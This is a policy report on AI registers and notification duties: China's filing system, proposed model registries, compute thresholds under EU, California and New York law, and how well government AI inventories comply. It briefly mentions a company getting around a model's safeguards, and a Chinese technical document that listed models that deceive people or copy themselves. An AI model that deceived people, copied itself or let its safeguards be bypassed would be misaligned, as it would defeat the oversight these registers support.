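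China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications on 31 October 2026, according to the September and October notice from the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The figures for the months in between are from Digital Policy Alert, Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's report on the previous notice.

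| Period | New filings | New local registrations | Total filed | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local registrations more than quadrupled between the spring and the autumn of 2026 and overtook filings in the summer. The increase may reflect companies building more applications on existing models. Fear of punishment may also have contributed, since a national clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products by July, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). If the trend continues, most new entries will come through local registration, which does not re-examine the underlying model.

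The notices have also begun to identify specific types of service. The September and October notice lists three services that run on the phone itself and one that imitates a human personality, but it does not count agents separately.

These totals leave out algorithm filings, which are far more numerous, so published counts of "registered AI" in China can differ by thousands.

### Who files

*Seeking the next DeepSeek*, by the research firm Trivium China, combines deep synthesis filings with generative AI records. The firm counted 3,739 generative tools in April 2025, 3,234 of them from the deep synthesis list. The dataset contains 2,353 company names, which the firm estimates represent about 2,000 companies after a rough allowance for subsidiaries.

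The number of tools is probably somewhat too high, because Trivium China believes the list contains duplicates. The number of entries is also a poor measure of a company's ability, since Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 and DeepSeek had three. The term "large model" appeared in 971 entries, but Trivium China suspects most of these were lightly adapted copies of a few well-known models.

About 22% of the tools belonged to organisations with ties to the state. Trivium China defined such ties broadly enough to include private companies in which a state fund held a small stake, so the figure does not measure state control. Foreign multinationals had 19 entries, or 0.5%. IKEA had filed a shopping assistant and Amazon a customer-service bot. Canva, an Australian design company, was the only multinational to have filed a tool for other businesses to build on.

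Nearly 80% of the entries came from Beijing, Shanghai and the provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu. Companies cluster there, and local governments also pay them to file. Qian found that dozens of cities in these regions offered between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Some companies will file products for the money that they would not otherwise have finished, and Qian warns against treating the number of filings as a measure of innovation.

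Trivium China used DeepSeek's model to help sort the tools by sector and checked 500 of its answers. Education had 222 tools, health had 203, and recruitment and personnel management had 44. The Chinese records therefore include some recruitment tools, presumably because job seekers can use them.

Few of the entries looked like agents. Qian found only three among the applications of state-linked organisations, including an assistant for the World AI Conference. This is weak evidence about the number of agents in use, because an agent used inside a company does not have to appear in the filings. The records also end in November 2025, before the growth in agents in 2026.

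### Censorship, learning and the cost of entry

Much of the procedure seems designed to control political content. The refusal tests and keyword lists cover only politics and discrimination, and the question banks need monthly updates because the censors' instructions change. A technical document from February 2024 told developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help make weapons, but the later draft standard dropped that passage. These would be some of the most useful risks to cover in a register of agents, so the Chinese tests would need substantial rewriting before anyone reused them.

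The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called information control a central goal of the Chinese rules but pointed out that the recommendation rules also restrict price discrimination and protect workers whose shifts an algorithm sets. The officials who run the filing system can also learn how companies build AI, because they see lists of training data and talk to developers before and after launch.

Some evidence suggests that officials have used what they learned, at least about running the system. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling with the number of filings and was thinking of reserving the full procedure for riskier models. That August the regulator's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to make filing cheaper for companies. By the end of the year, 105 applications had gone through local registration, which seems to be a partial solution to the same problem. It is harder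 to tell how much officials have learned about the models, particularly when new versions are not recorded. Bit Wise also cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing as saying that developers can conceal data they should not have used.

The full procedure is harder on small firms. A large company can afford a team dedicated to writing test questions and updating keyword lists, while a start-up has to pay its engineers for up to five months before it can sell anything to the public. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may respond by selling to businesses or launching abroad first.

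The available numbers do not show how many firms give up on filing. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 models, and only about 45% had completed filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to release them, and the regulator does not publish unsuccessful applications. Roughly 2,000 companies had made at least one filing by April 2025, and the subsidies must have covered much of the cost for some of them.

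Local registration probably helps small firms most. A five-person company can build on a filed model and leave the training data and refusal tests to the model's developer. But the company then depends on that developer and has fewer models to choose from. It mostly can't use foreign models, because this shorter procedure is available only for models that someone has filed in China.

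## Notification duties and registry proposals for frontier models

A laboratory that has trained a powerful model but not yet offered it to anyone may have nothing to enter in either the EU's high-risk database or China's filing system.

There is no agreed test of capability, so lawmakers mostly identify frontier models by their training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The usual thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

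Most of these laws only require companies to send reports. The most detailed plans for an actual register of models are still proposals.

### Two proposals for a model registry

Four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. They proposed a national registry of models above a threshold of size and capability, which they suggested setting slightly above GPT-4.

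A developer would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, for example in the US Department of Commerce, but would keep the model itself and the data files. Only the government would read the full descriptions. This was a deliberate departure from the draft EU law of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database.

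The sanction is the strongest part of the plan. A company that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures could lose its registration, and it would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. Hadfield's later idea of an "off-switch" builds on this. The registry would not set its own safety standards.

Hadfield and colleagues also expected the registry to help expose bad actors, since anyone who evaded such a simple duty would deserve a closer look. But officials can notice the evasion only if they find the unregistered model some other way, perhaps through its customers or the developer's chip purchases.

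A year later, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea out in much more detail. Hadfield was one of the authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it is better to read the two as one proposal than as independent support for each other. A model would have to be registered if it met any one of four conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
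- its developer trained it on at least 10¹⁴ tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads;
- it uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time while running (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts);
- it took at least 10²³ operations, and either its training data came mainly from a dangerous field or tests showed that it made dangerous work in that field easier.

The dangerous fields include biological weapons, cyberattacks, and an AI's ability to copy and improve itself. The authors chose the figures to leave out every model released before 2024 and cover the next generation. They would have preferred to test for dangerous capabilities directly, but thought the available tests were not good enough.

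The entry would contain many of the technical facts that the EU's form for high-risk systems omits. A developer would report the model's size and training compute, the amount and origin of its training data, an outline of its architecture, its security, any test results, and whether others could download its weights (the trained parameters). Similar versions could share one entry as a "family", much as the FDA lets a company register different strengths of the same medicine together. Grouping matters because one model can have many versions. GPT-3 had eight when OpenAI published it and later had at least fifty.

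A company would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, but would not have to wait for approval. The public could look up whether a model was registered, but little else.

McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on commercial buyers to enforce the duty, with fines based on turnover as a second measure. A phone maker that faced penalties for using an unregistered model would demand a guarantee from the model's developer. McKernon and colleagues concede that prosecuting every member of the public who uses a language model would waste public money. Not prosecuting individual users is sensible for chatbots, but it leaves a gap in enforcement for agents that private individuals run.

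They also suggest that registered developers could display a certificate or logo, which they at one point call a "stamp of approval". That description is wrong, since the registry would not approve anything.

### Objections to the proposals

McKernon and colleagues list several objections to a registry themselves. It would hold trade secrets and potentially dangerous technical details, so a security breach could do real damage. Detailed or frequent updates could slow developers down, and a government might not have the budget to read them. Companies also have good reasons not to register, including fear of further regulation, so a registry without penalties would probably be incomplete.

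A suspension is harder to enforce when the model can be downloaded. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can cut off access when officials suspend the registration, but it cannot recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. A law could still forbid businesses to use those copies, but the developer could not cut off anyone willing to ignore the law.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. On that view, a registry would list companies instead of models. Companies are easier to keep track of, since they may replace their models every few months. A list of perhaps a dozen companies would be enough for officials who want to know whom to call after an accident, but a buyer who wants to know whether a particular model is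 lawful still needs an entry for that model. The better choice therefore depends on the register's purpose.

### American reporting duties

The 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it did not create a register. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The reports covered current and planned training, the security around it, ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

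McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that no model had yet reached the main threshold. That month, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on what developers had done and what they planned for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought this was too frequent and preferred two updates a year. The order was revoked the following January.

By mid-2026, federal oversight depended largely on voluntary testing. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, the government's testing centre, CAISI, had a budget of $15 million, and companies could withdraw at any time. The government could still act abruptly. On 12 June 2026, it issued an export control directive on Anthropic's model Fable 5 that effectively suspended access worldwide. The directive came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier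 safety evaluations. Third Way calls this governance opaque and ad hoc.

In this episode, officials stopped a model without the help of a registry, so a registry is not essential for stopping a model when a single well-known company controls access to it. With a registry, though, officials could have known in advance who had tested the model and what the testers had found.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new model of this kind, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models. These larger developers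 can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not create a register of frontier models. Companies publish their transparency reports on their own websites, and California does not assign the models numbers. Anyone who wanted a list of every frontier model would have to compile it from those sites. Buyers also have nothing to check, because SB 53 does not prohibit the use of a model whose developer has failed to publish a report.

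New York came somewhat closer with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 aligned its definitions with California's, and the act takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Large developers will also file a disclosure statement, identifying the company and its owners, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office will therefore hold a small register of companies, roughly in line with Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument, but the register will not have an entry for each model.

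### Notification to the European Commission

The EU's AI Act has a separate procedure for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes such capabilities once a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can change this threshold without a new law.

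Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. Because of the second trigger, a company that reserves enough computers in March to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations by September probably has to notify the Commission in the spring, well before the model is finished.

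The notification must contain information showing that the model meets the condition. A provider can also argue that its model, despite the compute, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Unless the argument persuades the Commission, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. This is better than the exemption for high-risk systems, which providers assess themselves.

The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

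Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. This would be a public register of frontier models, but its entries might contain very little, because the article does not specify their contents. The Commission does not seem to have published the list by early December 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission declined to tell journalists which model versions were available in the EU.

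Because the list is missing, the Tallinn company that builds a recruitment tool cannot look up whether the Commission classes the model inside it as a systemic risk. It has to ask the model's provider.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, lists fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but describes technical talks with providers as the AI Office's first choice. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

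| Law | Main trigger | What the company must do | Does it create a register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Report training, security and test results to the federal government | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Yes, once the Commission publishes its list |
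| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish reports and tell the state about incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | Publish a safety plan, report incidents and file a disclosure statement | Of large companies, not of models |

### Working out a model's training compute

A simple formula gives a reasonable estimate of the operations needed to train a language model:

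operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Predicting each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. McKernon and colleagues put its training data at about 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens. So:

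6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations

This is almost four times the EU's threshold and only 39% of the American one. A company that released a similar model today would have to notify the Commission, but would not have to publish a transparency report in California. (Meta has longer for Llama 3.1 itself, because the EU's duties reach models released before August 2025 only in August 2027.)

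The formula also shows why McKernon and colleagues wanted more than one trigger. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10¹⁴ tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well below their compute threshold, but the model meets their threshold for training data. Developers have a reason to build such models because smaller models are cheaper to run.

Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a new model because most leading laboratories keep the figures secret. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Regulators therefore depend heavily on the developer's own count unless they ask for the developer's records.

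### Most of the year's Claude models fell below 10²⁶

In December 2026 Anthropic published information that casts serious doubt on the American threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some considerably fewer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports the figure.

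The low count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and guesses that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10²⁶. So the threshold may still cover the strongest current model but miss others that are nearly as strong.

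According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Under SB 53, the threshold may not have been the only obstacle to regulating the break-in, because the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

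When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than it affects most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This is a guess, since Anthropic cannot see their figures. Anthropic still deserves some credit for asking for a rule that is likely to cover more of its own models.

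Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If developers halved the compute needed for a given level of capability every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need only 10²⁵ a little over three years later, and the lower threshold would have the same problem. It would also cover models like Llama 3.1, which were impressive in 2024 but are no longer near the frontier. Any fixed threshold will need regular revision, which is easier under the EU's law than under a law that requires a new legislative vote to change the number.

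The figures also strengthen Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies. California loses the reports on the smaller models, but if Nesov is right about the strongest ones, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 and must keep its public safety plan.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, pretraining loss or perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower number is better. Unlike compute, it improves when developers find more efficient methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for tracking progress. Kaplan welcomes it as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. By design, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.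 This is a large omission for a register of agents, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from that stage.

### What compute misses about agents

Training compute describes how a model was made, but what an agent can do also depends on the tools and permissions it receives afterwards.

A dentist and a wholesaler might use the same model. The dentist lets it read the appointment book and suggest free times. The wholesaler gives it a company bank account, an email address and permission to order stock without asking. Only the wholesaler's agent could empty a bank account, but connecting the account takes no training compute, so a compute-based rule would not alert an authority to the difference.

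A small model can also become a risky agent. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B would take about 7.7 × 10²³ operations, one-thirteenth of the EU's threshold. The model would be less reliable than a frontier model, so it might be more dangerous if its owner gave it access to the same bank account.

Fine-tuning also adds very little computation. If the wholesaler trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of its own emails, this would add about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the original total.

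The number of copies matters too. A company can run one agent or ten thousand on the same trained model, and ten thousand can send far more emails or probe far more websites, even though the training compute is the same.

Compute is still a reasonable, if ageing, way to decide which models deserve attention. More capable models can plan longer tasks and use their tools more effectively. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would also record a model's purposes, its test results and how the developer monitors it after release. But their proposal does not list the accounts an agent can use, the money it can spend or the person it acts for. Most model developers could not supply those facts anyway, because their customers decide them.

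When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, it can consider the number of users, the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to", according to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. The Commission says in its answers to companies that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. It could therefore designate a fairly small model that is unusually good at operating other software.

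Designation would still apply to the model, and the resulting duties would fall on its provider. If the wholesaler built its purchasing agent on a designated model, the Commission might learn a good deal about the model's ability to use tools, but it would not learn that this agent existed or had access to a bank account.

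## How registration duties are enforced and how far they are obeyed

Suppose a new law required the wholesaler to register its purchasing agent. The wholesaler might never hear of the law, might decide that its software is not an agent, or might knowingly fail to register. Governments have three main ways to make such a company register. They can fine it for failing to register, forbid it to launch the agent without approval, or set an access condition, under which a third party, such as an app store, rejects any agent without a valid registry entry.

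### Finding someone who never registered

Fines require the most investigation. An official has to discover the system, find out who runs it and show that the duty applied. The offender isn't in the registry, so leads have to come from complaints, inspections, journalists or accidents. Even a large fine can be a weak threat when discovery is unlikely. New York City's law on hiring software allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. An employer that sees a 1% chance of anyone noticing would expect to lose at most $5,475 for that year. The fines in the EU's AI Act are far larger but also depend on someone discovering the violation.

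Requiring approval before launch lets officials examine a product first, but only if its maker applies. A company that doesn't apply is as hard to find as one that doesn't register. This matters less for the public chatbots that China reviews, because their makers have to advertise to attract users, and competitors that spent months on their own filings have good reason to report an unapproved chatbot. Hardly anyone would notice the launch of the wholesaler's agent, which has no users outside the company.

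When access depends on registration, the job of finding unregistered systems falls to someone who comes across them anyway. An app store receives every app that developers submit, including those from developers who have never heard of the register. Like the commercial buyers in Hadfield's proposal, the store needs a reason to check registration and a quick way to do it. It also has to confirm that a registration number belongs to the developer who presents it. Chinese AI apps must display their numbers, so a store that asked only for a number could easily accept a copied one.

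The bigger problem is that many systems never have to pass such a check. If an app store rejects a chatbot, its developer can often offer it on a website instead.

The EU's database has no compliance record yet, because the Commission has not opened it. Most of the evidence on compliance comes from registers that governments keep of their own AI.

### The US government's inventory

An executive order and a later law require US federal agencies to list their uses of AI. An agency can omit a use, skip some of the questions about it, or answer them wrongly. Anyone with a copy of the inventory can count the unanswered questions, but a researcher needs a second list from another source to find omitted uses.

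Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked an early round of US federal AI inventories for missing entries. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a paper on AI in federal grants, reports their finding that nearly half of agencies had left out known machine-learning uses. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites the same research as finding that roughly half or more of agencies had not published an inventory at all.

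In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the inventories for the 2022 fiscal year. Three agencies said they had no AI, and 20 others listed a total of 1,241 uses. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information about every use. Thirteen left out required details such as the office responsible, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*. Some agencies, including the State Department, had listed things that they later decided were not AI. Federal News Network reports that the agencies kept 353 of the entries from the public.

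These results are now historical, and they mostly concern blank and incorrect entries. GAO based its percentages on what agencies had submitted, so they are little help in estimating how much agencies had left out.

The current inventory, dated 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 AI use cases at 56 agencies, including 1,818 in pilot or full use. Estimates of its growth since 2024 differ because sources give different totals for that year. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 105%, from 1,757. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives the 2024 total as 2,133, which makes the increase 69%. The official files that Das and colleagues analysed also contain 2,133 entries.

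Much of the increase came from one agency. NASA listed 425 uses, which FedScoop reported as a rise of about 2,260%, so it must have listed about 18 the year before. Yet in GAO's earlier review, NASA had listed 390, more than any other agency. NASA is unlikely to have dropped nearly all its AI and then resumed using it, so most of the swing probably comes from changes in what it counted. Without NASA, the inventory grew by about 51%. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the overall growth probably reflected better reporting, new uses and NASA.

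Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these totals, because there is no independent list of the AI that the 56 agencies use. But Das and colleagues measured how well agencies filled in the entries they submitted. They matched 1,332 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and compared only the answers that the rules required in both years.

Some answers had improved. The share of entries with no answer about who had developed the system fell from about one in five to under 3%. The most important gaps were in entries for "high-impact" uses, which can significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 (45%) of the high-impact uses already in operation, and 94 of those 102 were at the Department of Veterans Affairs. That department had answered the question about whether its systems used personal data for nearly all of its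 2024 entries, but in 2025 it left the question blank for all 159 entries that needed an answer. The Justice Department went from leaving the same question blank to always answering it. Given these swings, a blank probably reflects how an agency handled the paperwork that year more than it reflects the system itself.

A completed field can also be useless, and a check for blanks would not detect this. For many of its systems, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards by saying that the person responsible had relied on the department's governance practices.

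Wrong classifications are harder to spot. They also matter more, because agencies have to provide entries on testing, monitoring and appeals only for uses they class as high-impact. Of 272 matched uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, they moved 44 out of the top class in 2025. They classed 28 of these as plain "not high-impact", which requires no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them. They put the other 16 in an intermediate class that does require a written reason. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its uses in that class.

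Some of the 44 changes may be correct, since the government had rewritten the categories in between. But the classification of PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, is hard to defend. Two Justice Department offices entered it in 2025. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain's register started in 2022 as a voluntary scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In February 2024, the government announced that departments would have to use it. That December, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out which bodies and tools the duty covered. Entries came slowly at first. In May 2025, Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across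 government* (2025) reported that central government had published 26 records over the previous few months and devolved and local bodies another 10. At one point after the mandate, the total was only 59. The Open Government Partnership attributes the delay partly to the work of searching each department's data for the tools.

The government then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every tool covered by the rules that departments had identified by March of that year. It did so, and the register has since reached 125 records. The compliance rate was therefore 100%, but departments drew up the list of tools themselves, so any they overlooked would not be counted. The promise also left out the many public bodies attached to departments.

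For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 national government organisations, chosen for their effect on citizens and companies, to list their AI systems. All 70 replied. They listed 433 systems, of which 22 (5%) were in the public algorithm register.

The register held 22 of the 433 Dutch systems, or 5%, but that share does not measure how far officials obeyed the rules. The 433 included 167 experiments still under way and 141 systems that the organisations had stopped using or testing. Only 120 were in use. If all 22 registered systems were among those, the register covered 18% of the AI in use, and some of the remaining 82% may not have needed an entry. Registration was also government policy rather than a legal duty, and the deadline for systems with a significant impact was still more than a year away. Members of the Dutch Senate,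 the Eerste Kamer, nevertheless quoted the 5% as the share of high-risk systems that had been registered, although the organisations had classed only 30 of their systems as high-risk.

The register has since grown. It had 675 entries in January 2025 and about 1,000 that September, according to a letter to parliament from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). Das and Guha's count of 1,507 in 2026 suggests that it kept growing. These totals cannot be used to update the 5% figure because they include algorithms that are not AI and entries from municipalities. Ministries promised to register at least their high-risk AI by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether they all did.

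The interior ministry decided not to make registration a legal duty for the time being. It preferred to develop standards that auditors could check, and asked the government's internal auditors to test how complete and accurate the register was. That test could be more useful than another count of systems, particularly if the auditors look for systems themselves. The Court of Audit had relied on organisations' answers without verifying them.

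### California's six high-risk systems

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to compile a yearly inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. These are systems that assist or replace human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on someone's housing, job or treatment in the criminal justice system. In the first round, the department contacted 204 state agencies and sent weekly reminders. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) gives a response rate of 97%, and no agency reported a high-risk system.

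The result was wrong. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that California's prison service was using algorithms to predict whether prisoners would commit further crimes. The state's employment department had also used fraud-detection software that stopped unemployment benefits for 600,000 people. Both agencies had answered the survey, so the high response rate did not show that the answers were accurate.

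The second round went better. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), the department surveyed 182 agencies, received answers from 175 and excused the other seven. Four agencies reported six systems in use, one in development and one abandoned. The systems in use include the unemployment fraud detector, a tool that looks for AI-written text in students' work, and COMPAS, which assesses prisoners' needs. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the prison service had used COMPAS for at least a decade.

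The technology department credited the improvement to closer checking, including meetings where it questioned agencies about their systems. But in describing the process, it mentions such meetings only with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Six agencies later withdrew their entries, including the Department of Finance, which had reported AI that analysed bills before the legislature.

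Meetings like these are good for removing doubtful entries but much less likely to uncover an agency that wrongly answers "none". Another 165 agencies never reported anything. Each agency also makes the final decision about its own systems. KPBS lists several AI projects missing from the inventory, including the state university's contract for ChatGPT, although some may not meet the definition of high-risk. The number of high-risk systems is still unknown, so neither survey gives a compliance rate.

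### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish information but not to register. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, post the results on their own websites, and tell applicants about the tool. The city does not keep a central collection of the audits, so anyone comparing them has to search employer by employer.

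For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audits and notices to applicants from 391 employers. The employers were a random sample from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. The students searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14, or 5%, had posted an audit.

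The 5% is not a compliance rate either, because the law applies only if the employer relies on a tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers could buy the same software and have different duties because their recruiters treat the scores differently. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. When the researchers contacted employers to check their findings, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

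Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". Someone who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, has no such tool, or has put the document where it is hard to find. Most employers in their sample hire graduates for professional jobs, so the 5% figure may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

Employers have a reason not to publish, because a bad audit could help someone sue them for discrimination. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published results are consistent with employers withholding bad audits. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors in the companion study said that many tools on the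 market fall below that level. The tools in the published audits may also simply have been fair.

A later audit by the New York State Comptroller also found weak enforcement of the law by the city's consumer and worker protection department between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

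The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but many complaints were unlikely to reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of them. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

### Unfiled services in China

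Chinese regulators act against companies that skip filing, although published accounts often group this offence with others. In spring 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator began a campaign against six kinds of violation, including unregistered AI services and apps that undress people in photographs. It directed large platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili to remove offending products and posts. By June, the campaign had taken down about 2,700 noncompliant AI agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). Some of these may have broken rules unrelated to filing. Many were probably customised chatbots users had built on the platforms, rather than software that could spend money or send email.

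MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* reports that regulators in Chongqing penalised four AI providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law. Other cases concern breaches unrelated to missing filings, such as the April 2026 action against the video editor CapCut and two other apps for failing to label AI-generated content, described in TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026).

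The generative AI rules rely little on fines. The April 2023 draft included them, but the final version dropped them, according to the accounting firm PwC (2023). Where no other law sets a penalty, officials first tell a company to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious. A suspension may be worse than a modest fine for a chatbot that earns money every day. But it does little to punish a company for the months it operated without filing before anyone noticed, so a company may be tempted to launch first and file when someone complains.

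App stores help with enforcement, but it is unclear how systematically they do so. According to Han Kun, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services on 31 July 2023. The store told developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China, including one from the industry ministry. It was checking for permits, not the filing numbers that companies now receive. Some stores also ask for filing numbers, but there are no published figures on how often they check them or how many apps they refuse.

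China's compliance rate is unknown, even though the country has by far the most experience of registering commercial AI. The regulator publishes how many services have filed, but nobody knows how many were required to file.

### Why people do not register properly

The most damaging cause is that organisations usually decide for themselves whether the duty to register applies to them. US federal agencies, California's state agencies and New York's employers all classify their own systems. The Dutch Court of Audit warned that organisations had an incentive not to call a system high-risk, because the label brings strict requirements. European companies that claim the Article 6(3) exemption will have a similar incentive.

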